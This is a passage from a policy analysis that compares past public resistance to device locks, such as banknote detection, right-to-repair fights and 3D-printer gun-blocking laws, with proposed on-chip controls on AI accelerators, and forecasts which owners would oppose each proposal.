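| Approved access for repairers | Deere; state repair laws; the carmakers' 2014 memorandum | Manufacturers lose their hold on repairs; an owner could also misuse a tool that restarts a machine |
| Anonymous attestation | Later PC security chips; Apple's Private Access Tokens | The recipient can check that a device is genuine but can't tell which one it is |
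| Exempt a class of device | Chips inside the United States; California's existing 3D printers | Exempt devices remain available to the people whom the lock is meant to stop |

A compromise sacrificed little protection when the lock was aimed at somebody other than the owner. Secure Boot is meant to stop intruders, so it loses very little if only a person at the keyboard can switch it off. The diesel power cut is meant to stop owners from leaving the exhaust-fluid tank empty, so letting owners switch it off would defeat its purpose. The router compromise also sacrificed little, because most protesters wanted to do things that did not affect radar.

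Exemptions are the hardest to assess. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law leaves existing printers alone, and the EFF notes that legislators also exempted private resale. Both exemptions spare ordinary owners trouble, but they also let somebody who wants to print a gun look for a used machine. Exemptions in rules against locks have the opposite effect, because they allow some locks. Most state repair laws exclude data-centre equipment, and version 3 of the free-software movement's main licence excludes business products, so a lock on a server escapes rules that would cover the same lock on a television.

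Two compromises fit none of these types. The EPA lengthened the grace periods for diesel engines, which also gives cheaters more time, and the Chip Security Act would accept audits in place of a signal from the chip.

### Locks that few people fought

The table includes these 18 cases because someone objected to a device lock and someone else wrote about it. Locks that owners accept leave few records, so the table makes resistance look more common than it is. There is no complete list of device locks with which to correct the proportions. All but one of the cases arose from an American law or company, and they are not independent, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in at least six. The cases can provide evidence of patterns, such as the advantage of protesting early, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that the next lock will fail.

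Banknote detection is the best documented of the quiet locks. Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* describes how Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist, found that some colour copiers detect a pattern of five small circles, which appears on banknotes around the world, and will not make high-quality copies of any paper that has it. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10 group of rich countries authorised a system to deter counterfeiting on PCs as well, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks gave the code to software companies free and asked Adobe not to publicise it.

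Adobe put the code into the Photoshop CS image editor in October 2003 and did not mention it in the instructions. Customers found out when one of them tried to open a picture of a $20 bill. Eugenie Foster (2004) wrote in *Cat's out of the bag*, an email from the Federal Reserve to other US officials, that events were unfolding much as expected, and passed on a message in which an Adobe manager said the outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected".

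After Photoshop began blocking images of banknotes, message boards filled with angry complaints about censorship and fears that Adobe would block other kinds of image next, according to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*. The block also stopped some lawful work. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) describes a designer who had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes but could not open images of them. But Photoshop still won't open detailed images of banknotes, according to Adobe's support page *Photoshop and CDS*, and the European Central Bank (2025) confirmed that central banks still support and use such systems. Their working group has grown from 27 members to 36.

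Several features of the design probably kept the anger from spreading:

- It rarely troubled anyone by mistake. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, could not produce a single false alarm in tests, and reported that Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they made too many.
- It did not report on anyone. The central banks' own page, CBCDG's *CDS*, says that the system does not track the use of a computer and that outside testers confirmed this.
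- Lawful users had another route, because central banks supplied approved images that Photoshop would open.
- No law required it, so there was no bill or regulation to fight. The European Central Bank wanted to change that, and in August 2004 it was pressing for EU rules to make the system compulsory, according to Business Recorder (2004).

Keeping false alarms so rare left the check weak. Murdoch noted reports that an image of two notes side by side could get past it, and thought that a programmer could probably patch it out. This mattered less to central banks because, as a Bank of Canada official told reporters, nearly all counterfeits in Canada by then came from PCs and inkjet printers, and many of the people making them were not experts.

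Secrecy also helped limit opposition. Since the 1980s, many colour laser printers and copiers have added a faint pattern of yellow dots to every page, which records the machine's serial number and often the date and time. Xerox developed the dots to calm fears that people would use its copiers to forge money. The public learned of them only in 2004, when they were already widespread in offices. This is an uncomfortable precedent because it suggests that the lack of opposition was partly due to owners not knowing about the dots.

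Owners of game consoles know that their machines are restricted. Most consoles since the mid-1980s have run only games that the manufacturer approves. Manufacturers often sell the machine cheaply and earn their money on games, and anyone who wants an open machine can buy a PC. One of the larger revolts came in 2010, when Sony removed the PlayStation 3's option to install Linux. Owners who had accepted a closed console sued over losing a feature they had paid for, and Sony eventually settled.

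Signed firmware in data-centre servers has caused even less trouble, mainly because it protects the company that buys the server, and corporate security teams ask for it. Some server makers also permanently tie a processor to their own signed firmware, so that it won't start in a rival's machine. That lowers the processor's resale value, but the people who notice are mostly dealers in used parts. Of the locks that have drawn little protest, this one is the most like a lock on an AI accelerator, and the servers' owners are large companies with lawyers, who could have objected. However, it never stops their machines from doing paid work, whereas an expired licence would.

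The 3D-printer laws show how far the banknote example can be extended. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) explains that the software would compare every design with a digital library of gun parts and reject close matches. New York's requirement starts in 2029, or later if an expert group finds it infeasible. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that California's governor signed a similar bill in September 2026, but Udinmwen reports that the bill's main duty can't begin until the standards body ASTM acts.

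The security expert Bruce Schneier approved of the banknote system in 2004 and could think of no ill effects, but his *3D Printer Surveillance* rejects the printer lock as the same problem as DRM. The two positions are consistent because banknotes are a short list of fixed images that a few institutions print, while a gun part can take almost any shape. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* describes how someone could attach a gun part to a model elephant, print the whole thing and cut the elephant off. False alarms are just as likely. An EFF specialist told Lieb that the software might confuse harmless pipes or an S-shaped wall hanger with gun components. One company that sells shape-matching software says the technology is ready, and it may well catch unaltered copies of known designs. It would have to be much stricter to catch altered copies,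 and it would then block more innocent objects.

### Why some owners organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. This explains why the farmers organised and most Photoshop users stayed silent. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later pointed out that rules which burden a few people and spread their benefits over many are hard to pass unless somebody campaigns for the many. Mothers Against Drunk Driving did this for the impaired-driving rule, and environmental groups do it for clean air. Central banks had the easiest task, since they had a strong interest in their rule and the burden on everyone else was tiny.

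Olson's theory would predict that phone and laptop owners would fail to win right-to-repair laws, because there are many of them and each loses little. They succeeded partly because businesses organised for them. The Repair Association's *Our Mission and History* describes a coalition of business interests that chose to campaign for all consumers because legislators listen to voters. In a 2020 survey by the company Waveform, 55 per cent of Americans did not know what the right to repair was, although more than 70 per cent of those who did supported it.

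*On ‘the Politics of Repair Beyond Repair’* (Lloveras, Pansera and Smith, 2024) studied the movement between 2021 and 2023 and found that its members variously described their cause as consumer protection, care for the environment, a matter of community, and the freedom to tinker. The slogan "right to repair" was vague enough to hold them together, and also vague enough for manufacturers to adopt. Lloveras and colleagues argue that companies increasingly allow repair while keeping control of the repair business, which describes Deere's 2023 memorandum well. The study interprets what campaigners say and does not test which description wins votes. But a coalition that needs a vague demand will tend to settle for repair tools, because only the tinkerers in it want the key.

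Manufacturers have tried to divide such coalitions with arguments about security. *Steering the Narrative* (Mann and Centivany) analyses the language used against the Massachusetts car-data law and concludes that safety claims served corporate interests. Such an analysis can't establish whether a risk is real, and the regulator's worry about remote commands to many cars at once was partly sound. A Cato Institute (2024) article makes the opposite complaint, that regulators singled out farmers as a sympathetic group although farmers could already fix virtually any fault. The FTC's count of fault codes that only a dealer could resolve is strong evidence against the claim about repairs. But the article is right that regulators singled out farmers as a sympathetic group, and this is a large part of why the farmers succeeded.

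The largest protest on these issues was over two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act, which would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new tools against websites suspected of piracy. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and many other sites went dark for a day and urged visitors to contact Congress, and the sponsors shelved both bills within days. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, which follows the debate through 9,757 news stories and posts over about 16 months, found a broad, decentralised network in which people with specialist knowledge did much of the work. Large technology companies also joined in, and the protesters owned websites that the public used every day. Few opponents of a lock have had a comparable way to reach people who had never heard of it.

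The 3D-printer campaign had no comparable allies. Legislators placed New York's rule in a long budget bill, and EFF's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) reports that hundreds of supporters contacted their representatives. They won some amendments, including one that reduced the charge for sharing gun files from a felony to a misdemeanour, but the printer mandate passed. The National Rifle Association also objected to such measures, but it has little influence with Democratic legislators in Albany and Sacramento. The Association of 3D Printing could have opposed the legislation as computer companies opposed Clipper, but it supported the legislation in both states, even though its chairman told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

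## What the record predicts for each AI proposal

The earlier disputes suggest that owners fight a lock hardest when it stops a machine they need, and that they are most likely to succeed before the lock reaches the market. The AI proposals differ a good deal on both points, and they involve different owners and laws.

| Proposal | Who owns the hardware | Who would feel it | Laws that bear on it | Likely opponents |
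|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Mostly foreign cloud companies | Operators who must run the software or admit auditors | Export controls; the Chip Security Act if it passes | China, other foreign governments, chipmakers' trade groups |
| Attestation of training or inference | AI developers and the cloud companies they rent from | Developers with trade secrets; users whom a service turns away | The EU AI Act's computing thresholds; Section 1201 | AI developers, free-software groups |
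| Offline licences and off-switches | Any data centre with covered chips | Every operator whose licence lapses | Export controls; perhaps Colorado's ban on parts pairing; right-to-compute laws if a state issued the licences | Chipmakers, cloud companies, foreign governments, property-rights conservatives |
| FlexHEG | Data centres in countries that join an agreement | Large AI developers; repair firms | A future treaty and the national laws behind it | Distrustful governments, chipmakers, repair and free-software groups |

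### Location verification

Of the proposals, a location check on exported chips is the most likely to take effect and will probably meet the least resistance from users. Operators don't seem to mind the function itself. Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, two sources told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet chose that system and controls it, and a foreign cloud company would do neither under the Chip Security Act.

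The chipmakers' argument that the technology is untested is getting weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, quotes NVIDIA calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want the technology validated worldwide before the act takes effect, and the fund replies that this is impossible without deploying it first. The fund is mostly right, although the June text would let officials start with one region.

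Letting operators choose audits would remove many of the remaining objections, especially at sites with no outside connection. It would weaken enforcement somewhat, because an auditor sees a site only on the day of the visit. Keeping any penalty out of the chip matters more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version that refuses to run unless it is near a trusted landmark. That would disable a smuggled chip, which reporting alone can't do. It would also stop a lawful chip whose landmark had failed, and the operator would have the same complaint as a farmer with a broken sensor.

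### Attestation of AI workloads

Some owners would want workload attestation. Aarne and Petrie expect buyers in countries under American export restrictions to welcome a way to prove they are meeting their licence conditions, since it could get them chips they would otherwise be refused. A developer in California gains much less and risks exposing how it trains its models.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to limit the exposure. A security processor beside each chip would write a "receipt" for every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. The processors would add up the receipts, and the regulator would see only a final statement of whether the model exceeded a legal threshold.

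This would remove much of the developers' objection, but a regulator who sees one line is unlikely to notice a trick. A developer could train several networks separately and route each question to the most suitable one, a design called a mixture of experts. The chips could not easily detect that the networks belonged together. Petrie and colleagues would also make developers report basic facts about their training runs, which brings back some of the disclosure that the receipts were meant to avoid.

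Security chips that support attestation spread almost unnoticed on PCs, and people objected when someone used the chips' reports to deny them access. The same will probably happen with receipts. Large developers will bargain over what a receipt reveals, and the user-control movements will take little interest unless services begin to demand receipts from home computers.

### Offline licences and off-switches

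Licences would provoke the most opposition, because every lawful operator would constantly depend on them. The easiest concession is to make licences last longer, but, as with diesel engines, this would also give cheats more time.

Foreign buyers would care more about who signs the licences. Petrie recommends splitting the signing key among several parties, mainly because a thief with the whole key could issue unlimited licences. The number of parties needed to sign would also determine how easily a government could shut down someone's chips, and no number would suit both owners and enforcers. Suppose five governments hold shares of the key. If any two can issue a licence, a chip would stop only if four refused. That protects the owner, but two friendly governments could keep a violator running. If four must sign, two refusals would stop a chip, so a diplomatic quarrel could shut down owners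 who had broken no rule.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licensing in parallel with FlexHEG, partly to reduce risk sooner. Owners might therefore be subject to an off-switch before they get the open code and shared control that FlexHEG's designers planned as safeguards, which could increase political opposition.

Without a serious accident or a smuggling scandal much larger than the present one, Congress is unlikely to require off-switches in chips used inside the United States. If it did, the diesel record suggests that the first wave of wrongful shutdowns would lead to longer grace periods, and perhaps eventually to a warning instead of a shutdown.

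### FlexHEG

FlexHEG's designers have already met several of the user-control movements' objections. In the 2024 design, the device sends nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and owners can compile its firmware from published code. To prevent governments from tightening the rules without limit, the chips could always accept a return to a minimal set of rules that only caps how many chips work together and leaves smaller clusters unrestricted.

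The small-cluster exemption would probably satisfy most universities. Somebody might link many small clusters to get around the limit, so the designers would slow the connections between clusters and set the limit low enough to account for future algorithms that need less computing power. A small cluster could still run a dangerous model that had leaked from elsewhere.

The design is much harder to reconcile with repair. If anybody tampers with the sealed enclosure, the device permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. Aarne and Petrie also suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. An independent workshop therefore could not open a broken unit or salvage parts from it. Licensing some workshops to do this under supervision would help, but it would also give attackers more places to learn how to defeat the enclosure.

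Governments will decide whether FlexHEG is adopted long before repairers do. For rival blocs that don't trust each other's components, Aarne and Petrie propose two security processors, one from each side, whose outputs must match. They think the security hardware might then add 10 per cent to costs instead of 5. Buyers would pay for that, but getting the blocs to agree on any rules at all is the bigger obstacle. Owners worry more about domestic regulation, which would need no treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that less secure and less trustworthy versions could help with it.

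### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a law protecting a right to own and use computers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state restrictions on lawful computing that infringe property and free-expression rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts use similar language for their strictest constitutional test, which few laws pass.

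The act lists four interests that count as compelling, and says that there may be others:

- making critical infrastructure that an AI system controls adopt a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres

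None of these fits a chip licence, but a state that wanted one could argue that public safety belongs on the list. The bill originally required something close to an off-switch, a shutdown capability for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but legislators replaced that requirement with the risk-management policy.

The act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so NVIDIA could put a lock on every chip it sells there. An owner who broke a firmware lock could still be liable under Section 1201, because the act does not change intellectual property law. It also does not affect federal law, so it could not block the Chip Security Act or a licence that Congress required.

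That last limit reflects who wrote the bill. According to Pluribus News, it came out of the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana whose board includes the sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, and it built on a 2023 law protecting digital mining. Right-to-compute supporters object mainly to locks that the government controls, whereas free-software campaigners object to locks no matter who controls them.

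In August 2025, the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted one essentially identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. A state that adopted it would get much the same exceptions. Gizmodo listed similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed to get out of committee. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, says that New Hampshire has also considered a constitutional amendment, and that Ohio's bill pairs the right with the same kind of risk rules for infrastructure.

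These laws will do little to stop a federal chip rule directly, but they help opponents politically by giving Republican legislators a ready-made principle for objecting to chip licences. The repair movement's arguments about parts and manuals don't provide one.

### The 3D-printer laws

California's printer law requires a lock on a consumer device. Owners couldn't stop it, but they seem to have won a condition that may keep the requirement from ever taking effect.

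In February 2026 the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2026) announced a bill that would have covered every 3D printer sold in California. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) set fixed deadlines. The last was March 2029, later moved to December, after which printers without gun-blocking technology could not be sold. The drafts also made it a crime to disable that technology with intent to make guns.

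Legislators removed both the deadlines and the criminal offence before passing the bill. The final text, as described in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's justice department to check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM has published a standard for the technology. If ASTM has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department gets two years to write its rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. A standard published just before that date could delay the ban until 2032.

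Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that the law is "effectively neutered" because reliable detection is impossible and ASTM will never issue a standard. Stevenson, who writes for the printing trade, is probably too confident. ASTM could publish a standard that only covers detection of unaltered copies of known designs, and the department might accept it. Everytown, the gun-control group that promoted the law, reports that it passed the Assembly 60–18 with support from police chiefs, doctors and teachers. New York's law also has a feasibility condition, but it is weaker because a finding that the technology isn't ready only postpones the requirement.

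Legislators in both states were willing to put locks on hobbyists' machines when they thought it would save lives, which suggests that consumer protest would not automatically defeat a chip licence.

### Foster's licence for operating GPUs

Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a much stronger bill than the Chip Security Act in 2027. It would require an advanced GPU's operating licence to be verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Foster has some technical authority because he designed chips during a career in particle physics. In 2025, Reuters described an earlier plan for regulators to write rules that would track exported chips and stop them from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act adopted the tracking but not the boot check.

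Foster has not introduced the new bill, so its scope is not settled. Suppose first that it covers only data-centre accelerators. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights estimated that manufacturers shipped about 3.85 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and sales have grown a lot since. Most of these chips belong to a few large companies. The government, or a body it appointed, would hold the key. Because Congress would supply the legal authority, neither the argument that defeated the broadcast flag nor state repair law would be an obstacle.

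The chipmakers would fight this harder than they fought location checks. NVIDIA has promised publicly that its GPUs contain no kill switches, and it would have to break that promise for every covered customer. American cloud companies, which the Chip Security Act does not cover, would also object, because a failed renewal could stop work they had already sold. The easiest way to placate them would be to exempt chips inside the United States, as Huizenga did. The bill would then be close to Foster's 2025 plan, a boot check on exported chips, and its main opponents would be foreign buyers and their governments. Repair and digital-rights groups would testify but sway few votes. Democratic control of the House from January 2027 improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but the most likely result is still a study or an optional power for the Commerce Department.

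If the bill defines "advanced" by performance alone, it could cover gaming GPUs. Aarne and Petrie note that NVIDIA's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre chips. When the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, the performance threshold covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and NVIDIA made a slower version for China. A licensing law that reused the threshold would apply to graphics cards in people's home computers.

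| | Data-centre GPUs | Gaming and workstation cards |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped in one year | About 3.85 million (2023) | About 35 million (2024) |
| Typical owner | A large company with thousands | A household or worker with one |
| Wrongful stoppages if 1 in 10,000 weekly renewals fails | About 20,000 a year | About 180,000 a year |
| Who deals with a stoppage | Staff with spare machines | The owner |

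The second shipment figure comes from Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market. The failure rate is an assumption. The totals include stoppages among only one year's cards, so they would rise as more cards came into use.

Few bills would cover every graphics card, but even a narrow one would affect many people. In 2024 the RTX 4090, an expensive card, was in about 1 per cent of the machines in the voluntary hardware survey run by Steam, the largest PC games store. Steam had reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, which gives a rough estimate of over a million owners, far more than the number of farmers who use Deere equipment.

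The forecast for this version is much worse. When the 2025 plan became public, PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* said the plan concerned NVIDIA's AI chips and not PC gaming. A performance threshold would concern PC gaming too. The 3D-printing trade association supported the printer laws, but game publishers, PC makers and shops would have sales to protect and would probably fight this bill. If NVIDIA and the right-to-compute Republicans joined them, the coalition would be much like the one that defeated Clipper.

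The lock would also work badly because tens of millions of older cards would have no licence check, just as NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining never reached older cards. Foster, or any other sponsor, can avoid nearly all of this trouble by limiting the bill to products designed or sold for data centres. Gamers will therefore most likely affect such a bill by leading its drafters to exclude gaming cards before any gamer writes to Congress.

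### Where American users could organise

Without gamers, a coalition could include experts and small businesses. Open-weight developers, who publish AI models for anybody to download and run, have the widest reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than two million models by 2025. The site's users could hear of a threat quickly, as Wikipedia's readers did in 2012.

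But open-weight supporters might split. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes chip-level attestation as the way to keep models open. Chips that did not attest to their workloads would be limited in how much computing they could do. A government without its own large data centres may be better off accepting this, since the alternative could be losing access to the models.

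Developers who modify models would see it differently. To keep a model's safeguards in place, Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting it so that any FlexHEG chip can run it but nobody can change it without approval. TiVo became notorious for the same arrangement in its television recorders, and the free-software movement would probably recognise it.

People who run models at home use programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on ordinary PCs. They would not object to a rule for data centres, and most would not hear about it unless it also applied to their own graphics cards.

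Universities own modest clusters and would be sympathetic witnesses. A researcher whose lawful experiment was blocked could also give opponents standing to sue, as the North Carolina librarian did in the broadcast flag case. The small-cluster exemption might keep universities out of the opposing coalition, which is a good political reason for regulators to offer it.

Small cloud firms have the most to lose for their size. They resemble the independent repair shops that funded and organised the right-to-repair movement, and a one-day licence failure could lose one of them an important customer. But they depend on NVIDIA for their main product, and the foreign ones have already had to accept Fleet Intelligence. The largest cloud companies might not help them, since big firms can absorb a costly rule more easily.

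Small cloud firms and open-weight developers are the most likely core of a domestic coalition. They could make a strong technical case to a committee, but they would struggle to put political pressure on legislators without support from NVIDIA or gamers.

### Few owners, and the spread to home computers

A sceptic could say that this overstates users' influence. Aarne and Petrie think a census of data-centre AI chips would be fairly easy because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of them. Those companies employ their own lobbyists and don't need the Electronic Frontier Foundation. FlexHEG's designers say the mechanism belongs in data-centre accelerators, not personal devices.

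The free-software movement's main licence and most state repair laws also exclude this equipment, and Vipra was almost the only critic of on-chip controls to base an argument on ownership. Even in the campaign against the Clipper chip, fear of losing foreign sales probably mattered more than the petitions. Someone forecasting on-chip rules would therefore learn more from watching Beijing, Brussels and NVIDIA than from watching repair campaigns.

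The sceptic is mostly right about data-centre chips over the next few years. The argument is weaker in assuming that rules will stay limited to data centres, because models are moving out of them. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. In February 2026 the Chinese Qwen team released small models with official instructions for running them locally. If a model that fits on a gaming card could help somebody build a weapon, a rule that covered only data centres would miss it.

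Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing might turn out to be dangerous, and that adding a version of FlexHEG to the most powerful consumer chips could then look appealing. They advise against it, mainly because nobody could recall the cards already sold, so a lock on new ones would hardly hinder a criminal. That argument is sound now, but it weakens every year as old cards fail and new AI models need more computing power than the remaining ones have.

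They also suggest in passing a cheaper idea, a small tax on general-purpose capability, so that most consumer AI chips would resemble game consoles and make it hard to run arbitrary software. This is close to what free-software campaigners have feared since Palladium. No legislator has taken it up, but it shows how a policy for data centres could end up restricting home users without anyone setting out to do so.

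Attestation could spread without legislation, whereas a bill to lock gaming cards would be visible and give gamers time to organise. Petrie and colleagues suggest that instead of forcing owners to update, up-to-date chips could refuse to work with out-of-date ones, and could refuse to send them some of the most advanced models. If AI companies adopted that rule for home computers, owners could still run anything except those models. Banks already restrict some Android phones this way through Play Integrity, without a law that the affected owners could oppose.
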